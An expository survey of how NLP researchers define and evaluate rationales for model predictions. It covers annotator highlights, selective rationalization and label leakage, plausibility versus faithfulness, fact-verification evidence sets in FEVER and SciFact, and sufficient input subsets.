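# What counts as a rationale for a neural language model's prediction, and why researchers do not agree

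## What is a rationale supposed to explain?

A rationale is a reason offered for a single prediction of a neural language model. The model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that no one can read as rules. When it labels a review, answers a question or rejects a claim, people often want to know why. The rationale may be a few words from the input, a group of sentences, a small change to the input that would have altered the answer, or an explanation in new sentences. Researchers have used the word "rationale" for all of these forms, and they disagree about what something has to do to count as one.

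### Classifiers and single predictions

The simplest setting is text classification, in which a model called a classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed list. For example, it might label a film review "positive" or "negative". Most classifiers compute a score for each label, usually a probability, and return the label with the highest score. The probability of the returned label is the model's confidence. Developers train a classifier on texts that people have already labelled. The label that human annotators count as correct is the gold label, and the model misclassifies a text when its prediction differs from that label.

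Someone who asks how a review classifier works may want a global or a local explanation. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all reviews, for instance by listing the words that usually push it towards "negative". A local explanation covers the model's prediction for one review, and rationales are of this kind. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey of more than 110 explanation methods in natural language processing (NLP), Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) warn that a model can contain information that it does not use to produce its answer. A translation system, for example, may encode the grammar of a sentence without using it to translate. Finding out what a model has learned is therefore not enough to explain a prediction.

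Explanations also differ in when they arise. A post-hoc explanation comes after the prediction, from an outside method that probes the finished, opaque model, perhaps by deleting words one at a time and recording how far its confidence falls. A built-in explanation comes from the model itself, together with the prediction. In one common design, one component picks some words and a second predicts the label from those words alone. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still needs checking, even though built-in explanations look more trustworthy. Its example is attention, the weights a network uses to mix information from different words. Many researchers took high attention on a word as a sign of its importance, until later experiments cast doubt on that reading.

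### Rationales for the gold label

The term "rationale" goes back to work that did not use neural networks. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) wanted to train a classifier from fewer labelled examples. A film review has hundreds of words but only one label, positive or negative, so the learning algorithm has to infer which words were responsible for it. The researchers reasoned that an annotator who has just read the review already knows something about this and could pass it on by highlighting a few phrases, which they called rationales. They asked annotators to highlight the most important phrases "that would tell someone to see the movie" in a positive review, and phrases that would tell someone not to see it in a negative one. Annotators had to mark enough to give convincing support but did not have to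 find everything.

The classifier was a support vector machine, which in this case gave each word in the vocabulary a weight and added up the weights of the words present. From each training review x the researchers made several contrast copies v, deleting one highlighted phrase in each copy. For a positive review they then added a constraint to the training:

w · x − w · v ≥ μ

Here w is the list of word weights and μ is a margin the researchers tuned. The constraint requires the classifier to score a review as more strongly positive with the phrase than without it. For negative reviews the constraint is reversed, and the algorithm may violate a constraint in exchange for a penalty. One of the researchers marked rationales in 1,800 reviews, averaging between eight and nine per review. With 1,600 reviews for training, the rationales raised accuracy on held-out reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%.

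In a further run, deleting the phrases from the training reviews made an ordinary classifier clearly worse, so the phrases held much of the usable evidence. In another, training on the phrases alone made it worse still, which suggests that a highlight that convinces a person may not be enough for a machine to learn from.

These rationales were reasons for the gold label, which the annotator already knew when marking text to support it. No model had yet made a prediction to explain. The deletion constraint specifies how a good classifier should behave. The first follow-up, *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008), described mathematically how an annotator chooses what to highlight, also to train a better classifier. More than a decade later, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that give rationales, used the same deletion to measure how a finished model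 actually behaves.

Even as reasons for a label, the highlights were less fixed than they look. In a check on agreement, one annotator correctly judged certain reviews positive while another judged them negative. In four cases, the two marked overlapping text to support opposite labels. One such passage began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". The wording of the instructions matters too. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, points out that "why does this review have this label?" is too open a question for annotators, so researchers ask a narrower one. Zaidan and colleagues asked for the most important phrases that would send someone to the cinema, while a later sentiment project asked for all words that reflect the sentiment. There is no reason to expect the same highlights from both requests.

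Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of human explanations and found that researchers use them as extra training signal, as models for systems that explain their own predictions, and as a standard for judging the explanations that systems produce. Only the first use matches what Zaidan and colleagues intended. In the other two, researchers use a person's reason for the correct label in place of a reason behind a machine's output. Lei and colleagues (2016) made the same shift from people to machines when they applied the term "rationale" to words that a neural model selects for itself. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, attribute this usage to history and argue against it, partly because "rationale" already names several concepts and partly because it suggests a human-like intention behind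 the selection.

### One review, three reasons

Jacovi and Goldberg also give an invented film review as an example: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The writer liked the film enough to want more of it, so the gold label is positive, but the model predicts negative. In its training data, "Iran" was a more reliable sign of a negative review than "disappointed", which also appears in positive reviews in phrases like "not disappointed". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" makes the prediction positive, but the rationale shown for the negative prediction is "disappointed".

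An annotator who followed the 2007 guidelines would probably highlight "Interesting movie" to show why the review deserves its gold label. The model predicted negative because of the word "Iran". The word that would best persuade a reader to accept that prediction is "disappointed", because it is negative and visible in the review. These three reasons have no word in common. The difference is easy to miss when the model classifies a review correctly, because a single word like "brilliant" can justify the gold label, drive the prediction and persuade the reader. The reasons differ when the model is wrong, which is when people most need an explanation.

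In the example, the mismatch arises because the designers trained the model to select the kind of words that people highlight. People avoid citing a country's name as a reason for disliking a film, so the model learned to display more acceptable words, which hid its bias.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives two of these relations the names the field now uses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it represents what the model's prediction depended on or, in the paper's words, the model's "true reasoning process". In the Iran example, "disappointed" is a plausible rationale and "Iran" is the faithful one. Support for the gold label has no name of its own, which has made it easy to confuse with plausibility. Researchers often measure plausibility by overlap with human rationales, which people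 usually gave for the gold label.

Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to separate the two properties. A full printout of a model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody could understand it. Alternatively, a researcher could ask readers which words they would base the prediction on, then present those words as the explanation of the model. The readers would find it entirely convincing, although it has nothing to do with the model. Cases in between are harder to judge. If an explanation attributes a sentiment prediction to "the" and "a", its oddness doesn't show whether the explanation is wrong or the model really does depend on those words because of some accident in its training data.

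Jacovi and Goldberg therefore insist on two rules for testing faithfulness. Tests should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality, because people who could recognise the right explanation would not need one. They should not use gold labels either, because a method has to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. Jacovi and Goldberg extend the warning to user studies. If a system highlighted random content words whenever the model was right and random punctuation whenever it was wrong, users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misstated what the prediction depended on. The practical danger, however, is misplaced trust. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, may take that explanation for the real basis of the prediction.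 *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites recent studies in which people often found explanations written by large language models persuasive even when the prediction was wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether plausibility is worth pursuing at all. In their paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg object to it as a goal because the person who receives the explanation wants to understand the decision, while a system built to persuade has a different aim. On the other hand, an explanation that no one can follow, such as a printout of the model's weights, explains nothing. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, keeps plausibility as a legitimate aim but scores it separately from faithfulness and from utility, meaning whether the explanation helps people do their task. That seems safer. Jacovi and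 Goldberg's objection is strong when plausibility is mistaken for faithfulness or replaces it in training, but much weaker when a researcher only wants to know whether readers can follow a faithful explanation.

### Degrees of faithfulness

No one can observe a model's reasons directly, so tests of faithfulness rest on assumptions. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* identifies three behind existing tests, without endorsing them. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model makes similar predictions on similar inputs only if its reasoning on them is similar. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. All three can be disputed. Lyu and colleagues counter the first with the example of sorting algorithms, which return the same list by quite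 different procedures. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change a large language model's output, which makes it hard to say what counts as a similar input.

Researchers had mostly used these assumptions to prove explanation methods unfaithful, by constructing one case in which an assumption failed for a method. Jacovi and Goldberg think this is unproductive. An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it must lose information and will be wrong for some possible input. Every method will therefore eventually fail such a test, so the test can't be used to choose between methods. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or faithful for some inputs but not for others. They left open how to measure the degree of faithfulness and how much is enough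 for a given use.

Later work, including *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), has taken up the proposal. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example of a graded result. In its experiments, models predicted the behaviour of other models, with and without the explanations those models had written for their own answers. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. An all-or-nothing test could not have captured this partial improvement. However, Lyu and colleagues point out that an explanation can earn a high score of this kind just by giving the label away. Sun still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available measures are proxies and may capture different aspects of it.

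Calling something a rationale therefore leaves open what form it takes, what it is a reason for, and what test it must pass. We can ask these three questions of any definition, and Zaidan and colleagues had clear answers. Their rationales were highlighted phrases that gave reasons for the gold label, and the test was whether a classifier learned better with them than without.

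## When is a selection of words a rationale?

Zaidan and colleagues got their rationales from a person who highlighted phrases. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, wanted a neural model to select the phrases itself. They had in mind fields such as medicine, where someone has to check the basis of a prediction before acting on it. Because the model would have no human highlights to learn from, they needed a definition of a rationale that a training procedure could apply. Much of the later work on snippet rationales, which are words or spans selected from the input, starts from their definition.

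### Short, coherent and sufficient

Lei and colleagues define a rationale as a subset of the input words that people can interpret and that by itself leads to "nearly the same prediction" as the whole input. They had no direct measure of interpretability, so they assumed that a short selection is interpretable, especially if it consists of phrases rather than isolated words. In their example, a beer review gives five stars for the beer's look. The rationale for that rating is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", which leaves out the sentences about aroma.

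The method uses two neural networks, a generator and an encoder. The generator reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of selection. Random draws using these probabilities then mark each word as selected or unselected. In the simpler version the draws are independent, while in the recurrent version each draw also depends on the earlier ones, which makes it easier to select whole phrases. The encoder, which later papers call the predictor, uses only the selected words to predict a rating between 0 and 1.

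Both networks learn together by minimising one cost:

cost = (r − y)² + λ₁ · (number of selected words) + λ₂ · (number of switches)

Here r is the encoder's rating and y is the gold rating, given by the reviewer. A switch is a point where the text passes from a selected word to an unselected one or back. The researchers set λ₁ and λ₂, the weights on the penalties for length and fragmentation.

Suppose a text has ten words, and the penalty is 0.1 for each selected word (λ₁) and 0.1 for each switch between selected and unselected words (λ₂). Selecting three adjacent words in the middle adds 0.3 for the words and 0.2 for two switches, a total of 0.5. Selecting three scattered words, none of them at either end, causes six switches and raises the total to 0.9. If both selections lead to the same rating, training favours the phrase. It may even favour selecting unneeded words. If the scattered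 words are the third, fifth and seventh, also selecting the fourth and sixth lowers the penalty to 0.7, even if they don't help the encoder predict the rating. In their beer experiments, Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁, so filling a gap of up to three unneeded words adds a smaller penalty than leaving it open. They also tuned λ₁ until the rationales were neither too long nor too short. How much text counts as the reason for a rating therefore depends partly on the values chosen for λ₁ and λ₂.

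A review of 145 words, about the average in the data, has 2¹⁴⁵ possible selections, far too many to compare. The training procedure samples a few selections for each review, computes the loss for each, and makes the generator more likely to choose those with lower loss. The only human input is the reviewer's rating.

### Which prediction, and whose?

The definition and the training loss do not quite match. The definition compares the encoder's output on the rationale with its output on the whole text, while the loss compares the output on the rationale with the gold rating. The difference hardly matters for an accurate model. But suppose a reviewer rated a beer 0.9 and the encoder would output 0.3 after reading the full review. The loss favors words that lead to 0.9, even though by the definition the rationale should be the words that lead to about 0.3, because the aim is to explain the model's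 prediction.

The encoder also never reads a full text during training, so the training objective does not constrain its output for one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, tested this on hotel reviews. Their encoder classified the generator's selections well. When they gave it the full reviews of hotel service, it recognised only 1% of the positive ones, and for cleanliness it classified every full review as negative. Many of those selections scored very well on the training objective but were not rationales by the 2016 definition, because they led to a different prediction from the whole input.

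"Sufficient" here also means sufficient for an encoder trained alongside this particular generator. A hospital that wants to know why its existing classifier flagged a patient's notes can't find out this way. Training a generator and an encoder on the same notes would give the hospital a second classifier, with rationales for that classifier's predictions. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, accept this and describe the framework as a way to explain the connection between texts and their labels, rather than a specific model's output. That aim is legitimate, but it is closer to the gold-label rationales of 2007 than the title *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* suggests.

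### The beer reviews

The main test used reviews from BeerAdvocate, a website whose users rate a beer separately for appearance, smell, palate and taste. People who like a beer tend to rate all of these highly, so a model could use praise of the taste to predict the appearance rating. To reduce this risk, Lei and colleagues trained on subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the ratings were less closely correlated. They tested the model on 994 reviews in which people had labelled each sentence with the aspect or aspects it described.

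The score was precision, the share of selected words that lay in a sentence assigned to the right aspect. For appearance, the recurrent generator reached 96.3% while selecting 14% of the words. Selecting 13% of the words, an attention network reached 80.6% with its most heavily weighted words, and a support vector machine reached 38.3%. All three methods scored lower on palate, at 80.2%, 65.3% and 24.9% respectively.

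This was a strong result in 2016 for a model that had seen no highlights, but the score mainly measured whether the model found the right sentence. Even "a" or "the" counted as correct in a sentence about appearance. The score did not measure whether the selected words expressed an opinion or were enough to predict the rating. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) called the task relatively easy because a single sentence with a clear opinion often covers each aspect, and the generator can find that sentence by topic.

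A second experiment came closer to testing sufficiency. The system had to find similar questions on AskUbuntu, a help forum, and was scored by mean average precision, which rises as similar questions move up the ranking. The encoder scored 53.0 with the full text of the question and 54.6 with a rationale of 11.6% of the words, so the selection was enough for the task and removed some noise. But a better ranking is a different prediction, so this result fits the training objective more closely than the definition. The result also depended on how the researchers trained the system. When Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment without first training the encoder on question titles, rationales of 20% of the words scored 43.6, against 51.6 for the full text.

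### Passing the label through the selection

Because the encoder never sees the unselected words, they cannot affect what it does with the selected ones. DeYoung and colleagues therefore count such explanations as faithful by construction. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) also says the design ensures that the selected words were responsible for the classification. But the generator reads the whole text, and its choice of words can itself carry information.

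Yu and colleagues show the problem with a toy example. The generator works out the label from the full text, then selects only the first word of every negative review and only the last word of every positive one. The encoder can then predict the label from the word's position alone. Selecting a comma from negative reviews and a full stop from positive ones would work equally well. The rationale is as short as possible and perfectly sufficient, but it explains nothing. Yu and colleagues call this degeneration, also known as label leakage.

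They also found signs of it in practice. When they trained the 2016 model on passages about appearance only, it tended to select colour words. From a positive passage that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it selected "dark-brown/black color". Reviewers usually begin with the colour, so the generator could use some colours as a code for "positive" and others for "negative". Accuracy on new reviews was only 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full text. This is what one would expect of a code that fits little beyond the training reviews, and it counts against the possibility that colour is a real but weak sign of what reviewers like. The sentence-level test of 2016 would not have caught the problem, because colour words do appear in sentences about appearance.

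The encoder can learn meaningless patterns even when the generator has no label to pass on. Liu and colleagues (2025) had a generator select 10% of each beer review at random and trained an encoder on these fragments. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. An encoder trained on full reviews classified only about 58% of the fragments correctly, so they held little sentiment. The encoder trained on fragments also did poorly on new reviews, so it had largely memorised accidents of the selection. In normal training, the problem can grow. Once the encoder associates a full stop with positive reviews, the generator can lower the training loss by selecting full stops from positive reviews, which strengthens the association.

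Liu and colleagues (2023) hold that rationales are sure to be faithful because the encoder receives only the rationale, so the remaining problem is to make them plausible. On this view, a lone full stop is a faithful rationale that looks odd. That seems too generous. The encoder's output did depend on the full stop, but the system that makes the prediction also includes the generator, which selected the full stop because of other words that the reader never sees. The full stop is therefore a very unfaithful rationale for the system as a whole.

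### Remedies

If the generator signals the label through the punctuation it selects, the real evidence remains in the unselected words. Yu and colleagues therefore add a third network, the complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from the unselected words, and they penalise the generator when that network succeeds. A rationale then has to be comprehensive as well as sufficient, so it must contain the evidence itself and not just a code for the label.

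The effect was clearest when the generator also received the label that a separate classifier had predicted from the full text, which makes a code very easy to learn. In a test on beer appearance with rationales of about eight words, the encoder reached 87.0% accuracy, almost the same as the 87.1% of a model with the full text. These rationales were nearly perfect by sufficiency alone, but the leftover words still gave 85.8%, so nearly all the evidence remained outside the rationales. With the complement predictor, accuracy was 85.3% on the rationale and fell to 73.6% on the leftover words, a clear improvement but still far above the 50% or so expected from guessing.

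Liu and colleagues (2023) object that a comprehensive rationale can still contain a code alongside the evidence. A complement predictor that trains together with the other networks may also pick up their distortions. Liu and colleagues instead train a second encoder on full texts and freeze it before training the generator, which has to select words from which both encoders can predict the label. The frozen encoder has not learned to treat a full stop as a signal for a label, so using one as a private code no longer helps the generator.

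They tested this with BERT, a large pretrained language model, in both networks. The 2016 framework predicted beer appearance ratings with 92.1% accuracy, but people had marked only 22.1% of the words it selected. Random selection would do nearly as well, since people mark about 18% of the words in these reviews. With the frozen encoder, accuracy was slightly lower at 89.9%, but people had marked 72.1% of the selected words. Freezing the encoder also brings the definition somewhat closer to explaining an existing model, because the rationale must now suffice for a network that never adapted to the generator, although the target is still the gold label.

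In their 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues try to reduce the encoder's reliance on meaningless patterns by adding an attacker, a second selector that searches each text for words that the encoder will assign to the wrong label. If the encoder has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker selects full stops in negative reviews. Training then pushes the encoder towards a fifty-fifty output on whatever the attacker has selected. This raised the overlap with human highlights in all nine of their beer-review settings. In the best case, the F1 score, which combines the share of selected words that people had marked with the share of marked words that the model selected, rose from 48.8 to 57.8.

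These evaluations use human highlights because accuracy is no longer informative, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Highlights are a reasonable way to detect punctuation codes, but using them reintroduces plausibility as the test of a definition that was meant to do without it. Low overlap with the highlights also doesn't prove leakage. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) note in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* that rationales are "subjectively defined and often vary across annotators", so a model may have selected good evidence that an annotator passed over.

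### "Snippets that support outputs"

Bao and colleagues also show how quickly researchers began to use human and machine rationales interchangeably. They needed human highlights on a large scale, could not afford to collect them, and used selections from the 2016 model instead. In the ERASER benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues define rationales as "snippets that support outputs", which is broad enough to cover both kinds. An output may be a model's prediction, but the benchmark's own rationales are human annotations that support reference labels.

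By one definition, a rationale should be sufficient to make a prediction but may not be comprehensive. If a review calls a film "dull" in one sentence and "a waste of two hours" in another, either phrase is a rationale because it is enough to show that the review is negative. A comprehensive rationale has to include both. DeYoung and colleagues collected fuller annotations for some of their datasets because the existing highlights had left evidence unmarked.

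The definitions disagree about whether a rationale should be comprehensive. Yu and colleagues require an ideal rationale to be comprehensive, which is how they guard against leakage. ERASER treats comprehensiveness as an additional property that some rationales have. The 2016 training objective of Lei and colleagues discourages it, because once "dull" has settled the rating, selecting a second phrase adds to the penalty and hardly reduces the error. The same highlight of "dull" is thus a good rationale for Lei and colleagues, an acceptable one for DeYoung and colleagues and a defective one for Yu and colleagues. ERASER also doesn't specify whether a snippet should be sufficient for a model or for a human reader. Lei and colleagues required it to be sufficient for an encoder trained for the purpose, but an annotator's highlight can only be sufficient for a human reader.

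### Keeping the model's own prediction

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) give a more exact answer in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*. They define a sufficient reason as a set of input features that, when held fixed, keeps a model's prediction unchanged. In a text, these features are words or parts of words. The definition does not use the gold label.

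Whether a set of words is sufficient depends on what replaces the other words, and Bassan and colleagues sort earlier methods by the replacement they use. In the Iran review, "Iran" is a baseline sufficient reason if the prediction stays negative when a neutral mask symbol replaces every other word. It is a probabilistic sufficient reason if the prediction stays negative in, say, 95% of draws when the replacements are words drawn at random from some distribution. It is a robust sufficient reason if the prediction stays negative for every replacement within a set range. A baseline sufficient reason may easily fail to be a robust one.

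The aim is usually to find the smallest such set. Bassan and colleagues prove that for a common type of neural network this search is NP-complete even in the baseline case, so every known algorithm becomes impractically slow as inputs get longer. Finding a set that is guaranteed to be close to the smallest is also intractable. They therefore train a network to give its prediction and a sufficient reason together. On a second pass, the network receives the selected features with the rest replaced. One term of the training loss compares the prediction on this pass with the network's prediction on the full input, and another keeps the selection small. The gold label is used only in a separate term that trains the prediction itself.

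This closes the gap that Lei and colleagues left between their definition and their training objective. If the network classifies the Iran review as negative, training now favours words that preserve that prediction, even though the gold label is positive. The protection against leakage is less complete. The same network must also handle full inputs correctly, which the 2016 encoder never had to do, but it could still learn to treat a few words among mask symbols as a special kind of input with its own code. The hospital that already uses a classifier would still have to train a new one.

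Rationales for an existing model have to be found after training. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) does this for networks that add up a separate contribution from each input feature. It distinguishes two meanings of "minimal". A sufficient set is subset-minimal if removing any part of it makes it insufficient, and cardinally minimal if the input contains no smaller sufficient set. A set of three words can therefore be subset-minimal but not cardinally minimal, if two other words in the input would also have been sufficient.

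Hou, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TEFM*, also apply the definition beyond running text, to large language models that predict deaths in hospital from admission records and detect attacks in network traffic. They cite Lei and colleagues and look for the "minimal input subset sufficient to preserve predictions". They describe sufficiency backwards in words, as the requirement that removing the selected features should not much harm performance. Their loss function tests it correctly, by comparing predictions on the selected features with predictions on the full record. Those predictions come from a small classifier trained to imitate the language model, because running the language model on every candidate selection would take too much computation. The selected features therefore preserve the classifier's prediction, and the rationale explains the language model only as far as the classifier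 agrees with it.

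## When is a set of sentences a rationale?

In fact verification, a system receives a claim and decides whether a collection of documents supports it, refutes it or leaves it open. A few words can show why a review is negative, but justifying a verdict on a claim usually takes a whole sentence and sometimes several. Researchers in this area therefore give rationales as sentence sets, the smallest groups of sentences that together justify a label.

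### Evidence sets in FEVER

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims that annotators checked against the opening sections of Wikipedia pages. When annotators labelled a claim supported or refuted, they also recorded the sentences that justified the label. One claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States. Supporting this claim requires both a sentence from one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and a sentence from another page that describes that county as the most populous. About 17% of claims needed sentences to be combined in this way.

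*The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a report on a competition that used the dataset, describes each evidence set as "a minimal set of sentences that fully support or refute" the claim. A claim can have more than one such set. The annotation guidelines use the example "George Washington was a soldier, born in 1732" with three sentences from his page. One calls him a politician and soldier, one reports his appointment as commander-in-chief, and one gives his date of birth. According to the guidelines, the soldier sentence is enough by itself, and the other two together are an alternative. As printed, however, the soldier sentence doesn't mention 1732, so it also needs the birth sentence. The two minimal sets therefore overlap, since each combines the birth sentence with one of the others.

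Annotators did not find every set, so a system can lose points for returning valid evidence that they missed. Thorne and colleagues had experts search all of Wikipedia without a time limit and found that the regular annotators had recorded about 72% of the evidence. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, most of them about individual films. After the competition, volunteers checked some of the evidence that systems had returned and found 308 further sets for claims that already had a verdict.

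### What an expert would accept

*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) applied the task to scientific papers with SciFact, a dataset of 1,409 claims and 5,183 abstracts. Annotators wrote the claims from sentences in which one paper cites another, and an expert in language processing negated some of them to create claims that an abstract refutes. Other annotators then compared each claim with the cited papers' abstracts and marked all the rationales they found.

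In SciFact, a rationale is a minimal set of sentences that an expert in the field could reasonably judge to imply the claim when reading them "in the context of the abstract". Wadden and colleagues cite Lei and colleagues for the word "rationale", but Lei's rationales were short selections that had to preserve a neural network's output. The SciFact definition refers to an expert and a document but not to a model, so a rationale exists before anyone builds a system and stays the same whatever the system predicts. If a model labels a supported claim as refuted, the dataset has a rationale for the gold label but none for the model's prediction.

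Whether a set of sentences is enough to support or refute a claim depends partly on who judges it. An expert accepts that "feeding rapamycin to adult Drosophila produces life span extension" supports a claim about fruit flies, because they know that Drosophila are fruit flies. Under the FEVER guidelines, annotators had to set aside their own knowledge of the world and be cautious. They were not supposed to treat a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer as refuting the claim that she is Canadian, since people can hold two citizenships.

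The phrase "in the context of the abstract" loosens the requirement further. One claim is that diets low in saturated fat harm infants' development. In the rationale against it, children in "the intervention group" developed at least as well as those in the control group. A reader can learn that the intervention was a low-fat diet only from a sentence outside the rationale. The rationale would therefore be insufficient by the standard of Lei and colleagues. It can also be insufficient for the system Wadden and colleagues built, which predicts the label from the claim and the selected sentences alone. They list such missing context among the causes of the system's errors.

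The infant example also shows a gap in the definition. Read literally, it covers only support, because a sentence that refutes a claim doesn't imply the claim. Yet SciFact also requires rationales for its 337 refuted claims. The obvious fix is to add that a refuting rationale implies that the claim is false, which is evidently how annotators read the definition.

### How much minimality matters in SciFact

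Of the 1,645 rationales in the dataset, 1,542 consist of one sentence. When rationales are made up of whole sentences, a one-sentence rationale is automatically minimal, even if it contains unneeded words. Only the other 103 rationales, about 6%, could include an unnecessary sentence.

Having several rationales is much more common. Of the 995 abstracts that serve as evidence for a claim, 443 contain more than one. One claim, for example, is that antibiotics reduce resistance to the bacterium *Clostridium difficile* by altering gut bacteria. One sentence of the abstract reports reduced resistance, another reports that the altered gut favours the bacterium's growth, and either supports the claim by itself. *Scientific Claim Verification with VERT5ERINI* (Pradeep, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes SciFact's rationale sentences as "often both necessary and sufficient". That may be right for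 the 552 abstracts with one rationale, but no single rationale is necessary in the other 443, because another would also be sufficient.

To check consistency, Wadden and colleagues had a second person annotate 232 pairs of claim and abstract. Agreement on which sentences belong to a rationale reached a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable for a task that requires scientific judgement, but the measure covers only whether a sentence belongs to some rationale. Two annotators who mark the same two sentences count as agreeing perfectly even if one considers them a single joint reason and the other two separate reasons.

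A further experiment raises doubts about what a system learns from these annotations. A model given both the claim and the abstract selected rationale sentences with an F1 score of 72.1, while a model given only the abstract still reached 60.5. Wadden and colleagues read this as a sign that a model needs the claim, and the gap supports them. Even so, the second model identified many of the rationale sentences without the claim. Presumably some sentences, such as those that state the main result, are likely to be evidence for whatever claim someone derives from the abstract.

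### Two ways to score a prediction

SciFact scores systems by abstract and by sentence. Under the abstract-level rule, a system gets credit for an abstract if the abstract is evidence, the predicted label is correct and the predicted sentences contain at least one complete gold rationale. The system may return up to three sentences per abstract. Under the sentence-level rule, a predicted sentence counts as correct if it belongs to a gold rationale and the system has also returned the rest of that rationale. For full credit, the label must also be correct. This rule doesn't limit the number of sentences a system may return, but unneeded ones reduce precision.

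Suppose a system labels the antibiotics claim correctly and returns the sentence about reduced resistance along with two irrelevant ones. Under the abstract-level rule, this answer gets full credit because the three sentences contain a gold rationale, even though they are not a minimal set. The limit of three sentences restricts how many irrelevant sentences a system can add but still leaves room for some, especially as most gold rationales have only one sentence. Under the sentence-level rule, the same answer has a precision of one third.

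The sentence-level rule doesn't enforce minimality either. If the system returns only the sentence about reduced resistance, it gives a minimal rationale, but its recall is one half because it misses the sentence about growth. It can score perfectly only by returning both, although either would be enough. This rule rewards finding all the evidence sentences without extras, which is closer to comprehensiveness.

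FEVER's main score also allowed unnecessary sentences, with a limit of five sentences in total. In the 2018 competition, the second-placed system had an evidence precision of 22%, while the system with the highest precision, 92%, came fourth. Some of the apparently wrong sentences may have been good evidence that annotators had missed, but the ranking clearly did not depend on returning minimal sets.

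*RERRFACT* (Rana, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) compares six early SciFact systems under both rules. ParagraphJoint has the best abstract-level F1 for labels with rationales, at 67.2, but ranks fourth on the corresponding sentence-level score. The change in order may be noise, because the top four systems are within three points of each other on each measure, and Wadden and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of about three points for their own system's scores. Even so, "best at giving rationales" is meaningful here only if the scoring rule is stated.

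### Minimal sets for a model

Minimality can also be a property of a model's behaviour. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, define a sufficient input subset for any model that produces a confidence score. They choose a threshold τ for the decision and call a set of input features sufficient if the confidence f stays at or above τ when a mask replaces everything else. Their mask is the average value of each feature in the data. A collection of such subsets S₁, …, S_K has to meet three conditions:

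- f(only S_k visible) ≥ τ for every subset S_k
- no smaller part of any S_k also reaches τ
- f(everything outside the collection visible) < τ

This definition requires neither an expert nor the gold label. It applies to an existing model without retraining, so the hospital from the previous section could use it on its current classifier.

Carter and colleagues applied their method to words, image pixels and DNA, but it works equally well on sentences. Suppose a fact-checking model reads the three sentences about Washington and supports the claim with a confidence of 0.97, and the threshold is 0.8. With invented confidences, the search goes as follows:

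1. Hide each sentence in turn. Without the commander sentence the confidence is 0.93, without the soldier sentence 0.90 and without the birth sentence 0.40. Hiding the commander sentence costs least, so it goes.
2. Repeat with what is left. The birth sentence alone gives 0.35 and the soldier sentence alone gives 0.30, so the soldier sentence goes next and the birth sentence last.
3. Restore the sentences in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold. The birth sentence gives 0.35, and adding the soldier sentence gives 0.93. These two sentences are the first sufficient input subset.
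4. Hide that subset and search the rest. Only the commander sentence remains, with a confidence of 0.25, so the search ends.

In the second step, the search continues even after the confidence falls below 0.8, because hiding more text may raise it again. For example, a film review might contain the words "not bad, brilliant". Hiding "not" leaves "bad, brilliant", which may no longer be enough for a positive label, but then hiding "bad" leaves "brilliant", which is enough. A search that stopped when the confidence first fell below 0.8 would have kept all three words.

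Each subset the search finds is only approximately minimal. Carter and colleagues prove that removing any one element from it lowers the confidence below the threshold, and that it is the smallest sufficient subset the search tried. The search may still have missed a smaller one.

### Why there can be several sets, and what they cost to find

For Washington, the search reported one set, made up of the soldier and birth sentences. The commander and birth sentences together also reach the threshold, at 0.90, and neither is enough alone. The search did not report this second set because the birth sentence was already in the first, and Carter and colleagues require the sets in a collection to be disjoint. This requirement limits the computation and keeps the output short. Their third condition therefore guarantees that the leftover text is insufficient, but not that the collection contains every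 minimal set.

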